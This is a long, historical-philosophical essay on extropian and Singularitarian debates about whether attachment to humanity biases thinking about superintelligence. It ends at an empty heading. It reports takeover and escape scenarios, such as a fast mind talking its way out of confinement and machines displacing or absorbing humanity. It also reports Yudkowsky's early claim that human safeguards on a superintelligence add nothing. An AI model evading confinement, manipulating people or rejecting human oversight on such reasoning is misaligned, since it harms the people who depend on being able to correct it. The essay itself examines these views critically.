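# Does attachment to humanity bias thinking about the far future? The debate among extropians and Singularitarians

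## Who the extropians and Singularitarians were, and what they meant by bias

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use science and technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Its modern form developed in the late 1980s and the 1990s among people who called themselves extropians and gathered around a small Californian magazine, an institute and an email list. Some of them, the Singularitarians, thought that creating an intelligence greater than human intelligence was desirable, and worked towards it. Both groups often discussed futures in which humans no longer run things or no longer exist, and they disagreed about how a clear-headed person ought to feel about that. Some regarded attachment to humanity as a prejudice left over from evolution. Others considered it a legitimate value, and a few argued that people who lacked this attachment were the biased ones.

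### The magazine, the list and the principles

Max More, a philosophy graduate who had moved to California from Britain, and his friend Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988. They coined the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Creed*, a critical portrait of the movement by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), puts the first print run at 50 copies. The two men later founded the Extropy Institute. *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), dates its founding to 1992.

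The email list probably mattered more than either. Perry Metzger started it in 1991 (More 2001, *Diminishing degrees of separation*) and soon handed it over. Bostrom remembers Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Hal Finney and the economist Robin Hanson among its more thoughtful regulars in the mid-1990s, but says that calling the general quality of the postings varied is "putting it mildly". The institute also ran conferences, and Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, gave the keynote at the 1995 meeting (More 1997, *Extropy Institute information*). The extropians' politics were libertarian. Goertzel thought that the vast majority of them wanted to abolish government entirely or almost entirely.

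More wrote the movement's creed and kept revising it. Version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) called humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence" and urged readers to hurry the move to a posthuman condition. It also said that evolution had left people with "animalistic urges and emotions", which sometimes push them into hostility, fear and domination, and which extropians try to rise above. More didn't conclude that any feeling tying a person to the present species is suspect, though these two ideas could easily lead there. His list of bad urges doesn't include love of humankind, he wanted values centred on "our well being", and the people he wanted to become posthuman were his readers. In an October 2000 post, *v2.5 vs v3.0*, he explained that he had replaced the principle of "Boundless Expansion" with "Perpetual Progress" because many people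 had heard in the old name a wish to "pave over the universe".

### Vinge's essay

The Singularitarians took their name from an idea that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce minds more intelligent than humans within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that such minds could design still better ones on a shorter time scale, and he used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which human models of the future stop working.

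Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind running very fast, while a strongly superhuman one is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's experience would produce any human insight. Even the weak kind seemed to him impossible to confine, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its captors has years of subjective time to devise "helpful advice" that would let it escape. He also did not expect laws to stop the development of such minds, since advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first.

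Vinge thought the new era could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest, given the various ways humans treat animals. He could imagine minds of human ability serving as components in larger ones, some of them doing nothing but signal processing. Despite his optimism, he admitted he'd sometimes be more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away. Yet near the end he judged the new era too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which presupposes separate, unchanging minds. He had already expressed both attitudes that later divided the lists, dread on behalf of humans and doubt that human categories apply.

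In 1998, Hanson organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* and invited 34 people to comment on the essay, including Bostrom, More, Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and a self-taught teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. For two weeks in September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list.

### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in practically every field. List members also called such a mind a Power, after the godlike beings in Vinge's fiction. Yudkowsky's preferred way to create one was a seed AI, which is a program of moderate intelligence that a programmer writes and that can then change its own code. Each round of changes makes the program smarter and so better at the next round, until it surpasses human ability.

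Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and list members disagreed about how fast it would be. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, bet on AI because he expected surgical improvement of human brains to be slow, since it needs years of lead time and has to begin in infancy to have a real effect. A year later another list member, Eugene Leitl, described the Singularity as a sea of turmoil that people might not survive. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularity?*, answered that with seed AI and a nanotechnology laboratory left connected to the internet, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". In a fast takeoff, people would lack the time that a slow one gives them to notice mistakes and bargain, so whatever the builders put into the seed may be the last human contribution.

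Uploading means transferring a human mind from the brain to a computer. Bostrom describes three steps. The first is to scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and photographing the slices. The second is to reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan and combine that with models of how each type of neuron works. The third is to run the result on a powerful computer. If this succeeds, the person's memory and personality carry over. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person survives or only leaves a copy.

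A posthuman is a being descended from humans or made by them, with capacities far greater than theirs. The word covers both uploaded people who remember a human childhood and machines that were never human. Somebody who welcomes "the posthuman future" may therefore be looking forward to a longer and better life, or calmly accepting a world that contains nobody they know. Vinge hoped at best that humans would become their own successors, and even then he wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown for thousands of years could have with the person it began as.

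### From the Extropians list to AI safety

In April 1999 Yudkowsky, then nineteen, opened a separate list for Singularitarians. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gives its purpose as bringing the Singularity about "as fast as possible". He called the Extropians list its parent and complained that it was all talk. Members needed his approval, and the standards of dedication could be relaxed for "any random millionaire". They were not to discuss philosophy, ethics and morality (except to cite them briefly against a specific proposal) or "whether a future is desirable in principle". He wrote that such questions were legitimate but belonged on the Extropians list.

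According to Goertzel, discussions on the new list led to the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to seed AI. A note in Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* dates the institute's creation to July 2000. Yudkowsky named his next list, SL4, after the fourth level on his scale of "future shock levels". The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* explains that readers place themselves on the scale by asking which level of future technology they can face with "calm acceptance". SL4 was stricter than the original extropian list, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. But the two groups remained connected. The Extropy Institute lent its chat server for SL4's first online meeting, and the groups' members overlapped considerably, according to SL4's chat page.

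Several of those people later built the institutions of AI safety. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and then founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. After Yudkowsky changed his mind about the safety of superintelligence, the Singularity Institute turned to making it benevolent, and in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two groups met on LessWrong, a discussion site that Wei Dai, a veteran of the list, described in *everything-list and the Singularity* (2010) as sponsored by Bostrom's institute and effectively owned by Yudkowsky. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, and its board declared the mission "essentially completed", according to the history on doc.surf.

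### What survives of the lists

Most of the evidence for the early debate is email. A searchable copy of the Extropians list, which its maker announced in March 2026 in *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. A successor list, extropy-chat, begins about a year and a half after the main copy ends.

The extropians' list was private at first, and More (1996), in *Is there an archive for the extropians?*, told a member that no archive existed for its first five years and that the public one was only a couple of weeks old. When Yudkowsky heard about the gap in 1999, he compared it to the burning of the library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Nextropians*, told him to relax because More had practically everything since 1991 or 1992. The public record still starts in the summer of 1996, so claims about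 what extropians thought before then rest on the magazine, memoirs and outsiders' reports.

Some copies are also damaged. Yudkowsky's 1999 announcement survives in two versions. One includes the new list's address but is missing most of the guide to permitted topics, while the other includes the guide but is missing the address, the links and the ends of many lines. Both give the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th", which is Yudkowsky's own mistake, since he wrote in April and 11 March 1999 was a Thursday. That error doesn't matter here, but a missing line in a post about extinction could easily remove a "not" and reverse the meaning.

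The larger difficulty is that a post is much better evidence of what someone argued on a given day than of their settled view. People posted quickly, to friends and rivals, often late in a quarrel and sometimes for effect. Some were barely out of school, and several later repudiated what they had written.

### Three questions in one

Whether attachment to humanity distorts thinking about the far future is a question about forecasts, values and choices. The debaters often treated the three as one, which accounts for much of the heat in their arguments.

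Forecasts about superintelligence concern how soon it will arrive, how fast it will take off and how it will treat people. People's hopes affect these outcomes only through what people then do. Bostrom wrote that big questions about the fate of intelligent life call for thinking in "a sober, disinterested way", free of wishful thinking, a standard that most participants at least professed. Attachment to humanity can lead someone to expect kind machines because the alternative is unbearable, or to expect slaughter because fear makes it vivid. Vinge suspected the second kind of error when he wrote that millions of years of evolution make humans see competition "in a deadly light", and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one grown from a human. Longing for the Singularity can also distort a forecast. Vinge passed on a friend's reminder that AI enthusiasts had been promising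 such breakthroughs for thirty years.

Some also doubted that forecasts of this kind are possible. If posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects, prediction looks hopeless, and attachment to humanity has no forecast to distort. Hal Finney, in one of the *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, thought the comparison was hasty. He argued that insects probably understand nothing, so their failure to understand people shows little about how much humans, who do understand things, could understand about posthumans.

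People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about values, meaning how good or bad an outcome would be, especially human extinction. Defenders of the successor view hold that machines replacing humanity could be a good outcome, comparable to children outliving their parents. Their opponents think something irreplaceable would be lost.

Choices concern whether to delay the technology, speed it up, or secure one's own place in whatever comes. They depend on forecasts, values, and what a person can affect. Vinge thought the outcome might be terrible but that prohibition was futile, so he looked for ways to nudge the starting conditions. In his 1999 charter, Yudkowsky chose to bring about the technology as fast as possible and sent the question of value to another mailing list. This makes sense only for people who have already answered that question or who think no answer would change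 what they do.

People can easily shift between asking what will happen and asking what is good without noticing. Someone who says "You only think AI is dangerous because you're fond of humans" is using a person's values to discredit their forecast. The shift goes the other way when someone draws a value judgment from a forecast, as in "Superior minds will replace us, so there is nothing to regret." Both inferences need a further premise.

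### What makes a judgement biased

A judgement is biased if it depends on something that the person making it considers irrelevant. One way to test for bias is to change something they consider irrelevant, keep everything they consider relevant the same, and see whether their judgement changes.

Suppose a woman puts the chance that the first superintelligence will leave humanity alive at 70 per cent. The next day her daughter is born, and she raises it to 90. She has learned nothing about machines and would agree that the birth is no evidence about them, so her attachment has biased her forecast. A friend then describes two equally happy and equally rich futures, one full of human descendants and the other full of machines. She prefers the humans because they are human, as she would have the week before. Here her attachment is the standard she judges by, rather than an influence on a judgement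 about something else, and by that standard nothing irrelevant has affected her choice.

Her case would change if she also rejected speciesism, the practice of giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Her preference would then conflict with her principles, and she would have to give up one or the other. The same preference can therefore be a bias in one person and not in another, which makes it hard to argue that all humans who hold it are biased.

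The definition doesn't settle whether her standards are right. Someone who believes in objective morality, meaning moral truth that holds whatever any mind thinks or feels, may call her consistent but mistaken. Pointing out that natural selection gave her the preference isn't enough to discredit it. That takes a debunking argument, which shows why a value with such a cause deserves less trust. The test also applies to detachment. A man who writes calmly about the end of humanity, on a mailing list named for how much future shock its members can take, might check whether he would be as calm if nobody were reading.

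## Moravec, Minsky and de Garis: machines as humanity's children

The best-known argument for welcoming machine successors appeals to a very common attachment, parents' love for their children, rather than asking people to give up their attachments. Hans Moravec, who helped establish the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). The extropians knew his work well. Max More included one of his articles in the proceedings of the Extropy Institute's first conference, in 1994, and Hal Finney was still using the analogy on the list in 2001.

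### Moravec's argument

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec expected machines to match human intelligence in less than fifty years. He thought only a cataclysm could prevent this, because every advance makes somebody richer or more competitive. Robots that outperform people would then push them out of every essential role, and could soon "displace us from existence". This alarmed him less than it alarmed others, because he considered the machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". Like earlier generations of children, they would carry humanity's best hope for a long future. He therefore thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

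Moravec (1999) regarded intelligent machines as our children because they "will grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values", as he wrote in *Robot*. In *Mind Children* he had also questioned how much of a person an ordinary child inherits. He called people "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture", a line quoted in *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's (1989) review for the *New Yorker*. Moravec complained that genes usually outlive the body in children and other relatives, but "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". A machine could inherit what DNA doesn't carry. The contrast is too sharp, since parents and teachers already pass on a good deal of culture, but it explains how he could feel closer to a robot that shares his ideas than to a distant descendant who shares only his physical traits.

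Moravec also described gradual uploading, which would let people become their own mind children. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, models a thin layer of brain tissue in a computer, and gives the patient a button that switches between the tissue and the model. When the patient can feel no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a machine. If the procedure preserves the person, there is much less to regret. His case is harder to accept for machines that were never human, and he often argued for both kinds of successor at once.

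The science fiction writer Charles Platt visited Moravec in 1995 for the *Wired* article *Superhumanism*. When Platt brought up the machines causing "our demise", Moravec replied that he didn't consider it a demise. He said robots would not mean human extinction, just as a new generation of children doesn't mean the extinction of the adults before them. He also asked whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera".

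Moravec was hardly a detached observer. Platt watched him chuckle like a fond father over an early robot that took five hours to travel 90 feet. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Dike Blair that as a child he had been "very disappointed" to realise he wasn't a robot. This doesn't refute his argument, but it makes it hard to describe the dispute as one between people who have feelings about the future and people who don't.

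### Pensioners and Exes

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted that companies run entirely by robots would produce everything, and that ordinary humans would live on the taxes. He proposed gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth, and called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Robots would have no vote. He had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could make them enjoy it, and he wanted designers to build laws protecting humans into the character of every robot company. He still didn't expect humans to be fully in charge, because companies competing for their custom would learn to manipulate them "like adults redirecting toddlers".

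In Moravec's scenario, people on Earth could improve their health, looks, intelligence and lifespan, but only within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to exceed these limits or become a robot would have to give up legal standing as a human being, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get complete freedom and a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space. Moravec called these emigrants Exes. He used the same name for the stranded space divisions of failed companies, which would have no voters to answer to and would alter themselves until their built-in laws hardly mattered.

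Moravec expected the Exes to settle most conflicts by compromise or merger. He thought former humans would probably stay decent, because a good reputation is valuable among immortals with very long memories. But an Ex that failed to keep up would probably be absorbed by its neighbours, who would use its matter, energy and useful thoughts for their own goals. He thought this might be the routine fate of people who stayed on Earth too long before leaving. A few might escape to deep space, like newly hatched turtles scrambling to the sea under swooping birds. Others might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance, like "Faust soliciting bids for his soul".

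The Exes appear again in *Robot*, where they frightened at least one sympathetic reader. In January 2001, Jim Fehlinger told the Extropians list that the first Exes would pick off newcomers as they left the Earth. Another member, Samantha Atkins, doubted that Moravec had described anyone lying in wait to blast people. Fehlinger, who had lent out his copy, replied that the image was "more along the lines of eating them". The 1993 article supports his memory, although Moravec describes the danger there more as ruthless competition than as an ambush.

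Humans who stay on Earth would not be safe either. In the synopsis of *Robot*, "tame" superintelligences protect humans for a while, but the future belongs to the "wild" ones. Moravec told Platt that machines in space would eventually want the Earth for themselves, and that humanity wouldn't last long after that, though "the takeover will be swift and painless". He offered hope of a kind of afterlife. Blair published the interview with a passage from a book in progress, in which a growing sphere of thinking machinery memorises everything it consumes. The creatures it absorbs might go on living as simulations without noticing the change.

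### Minsky's essay

Marvin Minsky adopted Moravec's phrase, but he started from an argument about medicine. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) argued that natural selection does little for people who have finished raising their young, which is why better health care has not extended the maximum human lifespan of about 115 years. He concluded that people who want to live longer will have to replace worn-out organs, and eventually the parts of the brain.

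They will also want better brains. Minsky cited a review of memory experiments by Thomas Landauer, in which nobody learned and retained more than about two bits per second for any extended period. Someone who learned at that rate for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would acquire about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Artificial minds could think a million times faster than human ones, so half a minute might seem as long as a year to them.

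Minsky reasoned that people who replace enough of their parts will have turned themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in asking whether machines will replace us, or in thinking in terms of "us" and "them" at all. This is a fair answer if somebody changes bit by bit and remains the same person throughout, as he assumed, but it doesn't apply to a machine that engineers build from scratch. Minsky moved between the two cases without comment. He later asked how many mind-children people should produce and who should decide their attributes, which are questions about new beings, not altered people.

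Minsky explained people's reluctance largely by psychology. While preparing the essay, he tried out its ideas on several audiences and took informal polls. At least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. They asked whether living five hundred years would be boring, and what they would do if they outlived all their friends. Minsky suspected that they secretly feared they didn't deserve to live so long. He also wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous, since they might feel they had little to lose. His scientist friends, who had plenty of problems left to solve, showed few such worries.

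An informal poll can't reveal a secret fear, and boredom and bereavement are ordinary reasons that deserve an answer. His audiences were also turning down a longer life for themselves, which is different from objecting to successors. On the fear of replacement, the essay offers only the remark that most people will be "fearful of change" and the advice to stop separating ourselves from our successors.

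Minsky had more respect for the objection that the old must die so that the young can weed out their worn-out ideas, but he replied that new humans won't help much if the whole species is approaching its intellectual limits. Although both men used the language of parents and children, Moravec praised parents who bow out, while Minsky wanted them to stay and get better brains. Minsky too ended by appealing to family feeling. He wrote that robots will inherit the Earth "but they will be our children", and that because people owe their minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, they must not let that work end in "meaningless waste".

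### Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who tried to build artificial brains by evolving neural networks, expected people to fight a world war over the same prospect. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) had already predicted that the question of which species should be dominant would govern twenty-first-century politics. He called a machine of godlike intelligence an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect".

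In *The Artilect War*, a conference paper with the same title as his 2005 book, de Garis gave figures for how godlike an artilect, or artificial intellect, would be. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal at up to ten bits per second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits per second. He calculated that a handheld device storing one bit on each atom could reach 10⁴⁰ bits per second, and a machine the size of an asteroid 10⁵². These figures measure switching speed, not intelligence, and he conceded that engineers would also have to learn from neuroscience how brains turn such activity into thought.

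De Garis predicted that people would divide into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects, Terrans want to prevent it, and Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. The Cyborgs' view resembles Minsky's, and some of them hope to avoid the conflict by having everyone convert. De Garis thought this would fail because Terrans would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect.

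In de Garis's account, Cosmists compare a "puny" eighty-year life with a universe of a trillion trillion stars and find ordinary human preoccupations pathetic. Most have no religion but still feel religious impulses, which building gods would satisfy. Terrans are horrified by the thought of their children turning into something "utterly alien", and reject the idea "viscerally".

Somebody who felt no revulsion at artilects could still make the Terrans' arguments, as de Garis himself lists them. The main one is that artilects might come to regard humans as pests and exterminate them. The Terrans add that machines produced by artificial evolution would be too complex to predict, and that Cosmists have no right to gamble with everyone else's lives. The Cosmists rely heavily on awe, and they also maintain that people are bound to build artilects because curiosity and striving are "built into our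 genes". Any argument that discredits the Terrans' fear because it evolved would also discredit the Cosmists' striving.

De Garis expected Terrans to strike first, since they would lose their chance once artilects existed. They would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the deaths of billions. The Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves, and the resulting war would kill billions anyway. He got this figure by extending a curve of war deaths from one million in the Napoleonic wars through the two world wars, which is weak evidence for a forecast a century ahead. The AI researcher Chris Malcolm described such scenarios as "entertaining science fiction horror stories", according to Fandom's *Hugo de Garis*. On the Extropians list, Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997) had contrasted Moravec, who expected machines in space to leave the Earth alone for some time,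 with de Garis, who expected the Terrans to chase the Cosmists into space and try to destroy them.

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe humanity out. The votes usually fell between 60 to 40 in favour and 60 to 40 against. They don't measure how many people would accept extinction, because some who voted yes may have thought the risk small. De Garis said that he, like many others, felt both awe and horror.

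### Testing the comparison with children

Much of the early criticism of Moravec simply expressed horror. According to Platt, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in a long essay about it. Paul Fernhout took the analogy of machines as children more seriously. He spent nine months visiting Moravec's laboratory in 1986, while Moravec was writing the book, and a researcher there told him that intelligent robots would make humans obsolete in fifty years or so. Fernhout was shaken that the researcher thought this was good and had the skill to help bring it about. He wrote an essay in response around 1992 and posted it in *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* (Fernhout 2008).

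Parents usually enjoy finding something of themselves in their children. Fernhout doubted that machines would think or feel like humans, if only because they would face different problems of survival. Leithauser thought mortality shapes human life and art so thoroughly that people who made themselves immortal might make themselves extinct by doing so. Moravec could reply that parents also love children who turn out quite unlike them, as Fernhout observed. But even those children have human senses, a human body and a human range of feelings, and a machine may have none of these. Moravec's assurance that machines will share our goals is also weakest for the machines that matter most. These are the wild ones, which dominate the future in his account and rewrite themselves under competitive pressure, while the tame ones have human laws built in. He expected the wild machines to behave decently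 mainly because it would benefit them, and that reason would apply equally to strangers.

Parents look after their children for years, and grown children sometimes look after their parents in return. In Moravec's scheme, the machines that look after humans do so because engineers have designed them to enjoy servitude, and the free machines owe humans nothing. A good son or daughter cares for their parents freely, but Moravec offered no mechanism that would reliably produce such a machine, only the hope that some of its makers' priorities would survive in it. Only a few engineers would train these machines, so to most people they would be like another family's children.

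Building an artilect puts other people's lives at risk, and this is the Terrans' complaint. Having a child normally doesn't, so nobody thinks parents need their neighbours' permission. Moravec answered Platt on this point by appealing to the market. People would choose to buy a housecleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that seems to love them. But buying a cleaning robot doesn't mean agreeing to the end of the human race, and people who never buy one get the same future. Moravec had just told Platt that progress is "inflicted on people" as evolution is, and that those who disliked it would get used to it, whereas Fernhout thought most people would fight.

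Fernhout saw that the analogy between machines and children fails because individual humans have a maximum lifespan and the human species doesn't. Parents often live alongside their children for decades and then die of old age, which their children don't cause and couldn't prevent by staying small. A parent species can live alongside a newer one and even outlast it. His favourite example was the hydra, a brainless freshwater animal about five millimetres long, which has survived for tens of millions of years and which much cleverer creatures have little reason to exterminate. Moravec did argue that something will eventually overwhelm an Earth-bound humanity, perhaps a large comet or an unstable sun. That is a good reason to have descendants elsewhere, but not for humanity to die out before such a disaster.

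Machines that exterminated humanity would still be its successors in a thin sense, just as a man whose son murders him for his house still has a son to continue the family line. But nobody would console the man beforehand by telling him that children always outlive their parents, because that thought is bearable only if the children wait for their parents to die. The analogy fits much better if people gradually and voluntarily stop having babies, and spend their last decades among machines they know and like. Moravec's forecast is closer to the murder. A painless takeover spares the victims suffering, but it still takes everything else from them. Moravec also promises that the machines will recreate people as simulations, but if that happens, people survive and don't need the consolation of having successors.

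The analogy with children makes it harder to object to attachment to humanity as a bias. Suppose superior machines arrived from another star, identical to the ones Moravec hoped for except that no human helped make them. If all that matters is that greater minds fill the universe, he should welcome them just as warmly, and he doesn't need the analogy. If it matters that the machines come from us, he is giving weight to ancestry. Later defenders of machine successors, including Hanson, called the fear of such machines a prejudice, but someone who relies on parental love can't object to partiality as such, because he is asking for the same partiality toward machines.

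## Yudkowsky's 1998 argument for superintelligence without assuming that humans matter

In December 1998 Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list that a rational being with no goals at all would still have reason to create a superintelligence. Unlike Moravec's case for machine successors, his argument does not rely on affection for whatever humanity leaves behind. The following summer, Yudkowsky said that if Moravec really believed it right for machines to replace people, he was "still only half a fanatic". Yudkowsky took no side on that question, saying it was "not my job" to care. He said he would move against anyone who tried to program human extinction into the first AIs, just as he would against anyone who insisted on human survival at all costs.

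### The argument

Yudkowsky's argument came out of a quarrel with Paul Hughes, another list member, who put his own survival first. Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 2 December that people who do this may think they are being cagey and selfish, but are "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He regarded human goals as a legacy of hunter-gatherer life that served evolution's purposes rather than people's own, and fun as another arbitrary set of evolutionary instructions. He compared choosing the wrong goal to having a hallucination. He said that his own basic goal, the Singularity, came from logic alone, and he defied anyone to find a shorter chain of reasoning that didn't assume its own conclusion. Alejandro Dubrovsky asked to see the chain, and Yudkowsky posted it.

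The argument starts with an agent that has no goals and gives everything a value of zero. Either at least one goal has some value, or none does. Nobody knows how likely each possibility is, but Yudkowsky thought this didn't matter, because if nothing has value, every choice is equally good. The agent can therefore act as if something has value, even though it hasn't proved this and doesn't know what the valuable thing is.

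To derive a plan from this, Yudkowsky added two claims about the world, which he considered very probable but too complex to justify in the post. One is that superintelligence is the best way to find out what has value. The other is that a superintelligence will try to work out the correct values and act on them. If both are true, the agent should create a superintelligence.

### Why the empty case cancels

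The cancelling step is easier to check as a calculation. Let p be the probability that some goal has value, and let V(a) be the value of taking action a. The expected value of the action is then:

EV(a) = p · E[V(a) | some goal has value] + (1 − p) · 0

Suppose an agent can either build a superintelligence or refrain, and let p be the probability that anything has value. If anything does, building has an expected value of 10 and refraining has 4. The totals are then 9 and 3.6 when p is 0.9, and 0.1 and 0.04 when p is 0.01. Building has two and a half times the expected value of refraining for any p above zero. If p is zero, both options have an expected value of zero, so the agent loses nothing by building.

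In February 1999 Yudkowsky wrote the step out in formal notation for Bostrom, and stressed that the AI acts as if something has value without assuming that it does. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, which list members had already brought up, but it is sounder in one respect, because it does not need Pascal's infinite reward to make up for a possibly small probability. It needs only the fact that if nothing matters, nothing counts as a loss, including wasted effort or an early death.

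This part of the argument works, but it proves less than it seems to. The 10 and the 4 were assumed, and if we swap them, the same calculation favors refraining for every p above zero. Cancelling the empty case answers the nihilist who says there's no point in doing anything because nothing matters, but it doesn't support superintelligence in particular. That support has to come from the two claims Yudkowsky didn't defend.

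Dubrovsky asked why anyone should assume that the unknown value was positive. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could know whether life was good or bad, but thought it "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out and act on the answer. Presumably this includes ending life if it turned out to be bad. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) also considers the case in which the superintelligence becomes certain that all goals have zero value. Yudkowsky expected it to go quiet, an outcome he summed up as "Who cares?" and gave a "moderate probability".

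### Externalism

Yudkowsky based the argument on a view of morality he called Externalism. In January 1999 he reduced it to three rules, in answer to a member who had written that murder and genocide are wrong only because people make them so. First, morality is an objective reality outside us, and what to do is a question of fact, like the mass of a particle. Second, "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." Third, because morality doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, human instincts can't influence it, and it is probably as strange and unintuitive as quantum physics.

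When Hal Finney asked whether objective morality exists, Yudkowsky said the only honest answer was "I don't know", and added that he could see no good reason why objective reality should exist either. He justified acting on the assumption that objective morality exists with another small wager. If there were no objective answers, he could do whatever he wanted without being truly wrong, and he wanted to act as if there were some.

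Yudkowsky's opponents could use that wager just as well. If there are no objective answers, someone who wants humanity to survive can also do whatever she wants without being truly wrong. Yudkowsky would go by what he wants in that case, so other people should be able to go by what they want.

The third rule also doesn't support everything he concluded from it. Even if moral truth is independent of human instincts, those instincts might still be a fairly good guide to it, just as people see cliffs rather well although a cliff's shape doesn't depend on their eyesight. To conclude that the truth is probably strange, Yudkowsky needed a further premise, that evolution had no tendency to produce creatures with correct values. He had offered such a premise to Dubrovsky, pointing out that natural selection is a competition between genes and that he would need excellent evidence to believe that values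 produced this way match reality. This debunking argument is reasonable for somebody who already believes in objective morality, but it has much less force against people who never thought their love of humanity reflected an external fact.

Externalism, Yudkowsky's view, treats concern for humans as a premise that somebody has to prove. A programmer who wants a utilitarian AI has to give a goal called "happiness" a positive value without justification, whereas one who follows Externalism can leave every goal at zero. Yudkowsky therefore thought that Occam's razor favoured Externalism. He wanted "a chain of logic leading right back to a blank slate", and said that to call a value subjective meant "evolution is pulling my strings" or "I don't want to justify my assumptions." Nobody can derive the value of humanity's survival from nothing, any more than the value of happiness, so by this standard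 anyone who builds it into an AI is guessing.

Keith Elis, one of perhaps twenty people Yudkowsky considered relatively sane, supported him with a substitution test. The test replaces "happiness" with "sadness" in a sentence that makes happiness the goal of life. The result sounds ridiculous, but Elis thought it no more arbitrary than the original, since people merely happen to like happiness better. Yudkowsky agreed and said that true statements are hard to swap in this way because so much else depends on them, whereas switching two gods in a creation myth has no effect.

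Elis's test shows that the value of happiness is unproven, but the same is true of any other starting point, including Yudkowsky's wish for "the real answers, not evolution's trick questions". An agent that begins with every value at zero wants neither real answers nor happy people. Curiosity and the dislike of being fooled also have an evolutionary history, yet Yudkowsky exempted his wish for real answers from the standard he applied to other people's attachments.

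After setting out the three rules, Yudkowsky quoted a speech from Terry Pratchett's novel *Soul Music* in which Death asks whether any human anywhere knows what duty means. He evidently felt a duty whose content he couldn't specify. That is a strong emotional commitment, although he presented it as what remains when someone sets all such commitments aside.

### What this left for humans

Externalism doesn't imply that people are worthless, and Yudkowsky held that nobody knew whether they were. In *Singularity Analysis*, he argued that the outcome for humans depended on whether superintelligences would need atoms or care about efficiency, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed the atoms and didn't value humans, "we're dead". If they valued humans and believed in forced upgrades, people would become superintelligences themselves. If they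 valued humans but didn't force anyone, people would live in a simulated world until they were ready to grow up. If they neither needed atoms nor valued humans, they would probably give people all the computing capacity they wanted, or leave them alone. Yudkowsky reported excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said that the arguments changed monthly.

Yudkowsky accepted limits, at least in practice, on the means of reaching the Singularity. He told Dubrovsky that somebody who behaved as if the Singularity overruled every other moral consideration would probably end up in prison, and that people have to respect one another's wishes to get along. But these limits concerned how he treated other humans on the way to superintelligence. About the outcome itself, he told Elis, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them".

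To readers who felt they should do more to protect humanity, Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence will recognize whether protecting it is right and do so if it is, and that otherwise nobody should want it done. Anyone who accepts the two claims about superintelligence will find it hard to say what a human safeguard could add. Bostrom rejected this answer, partly because he thought that people already know some moral truths. Yudkowsky conceded that his argument would fail if anybody did know the objective morality.

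### The meaning-of-life FAQ

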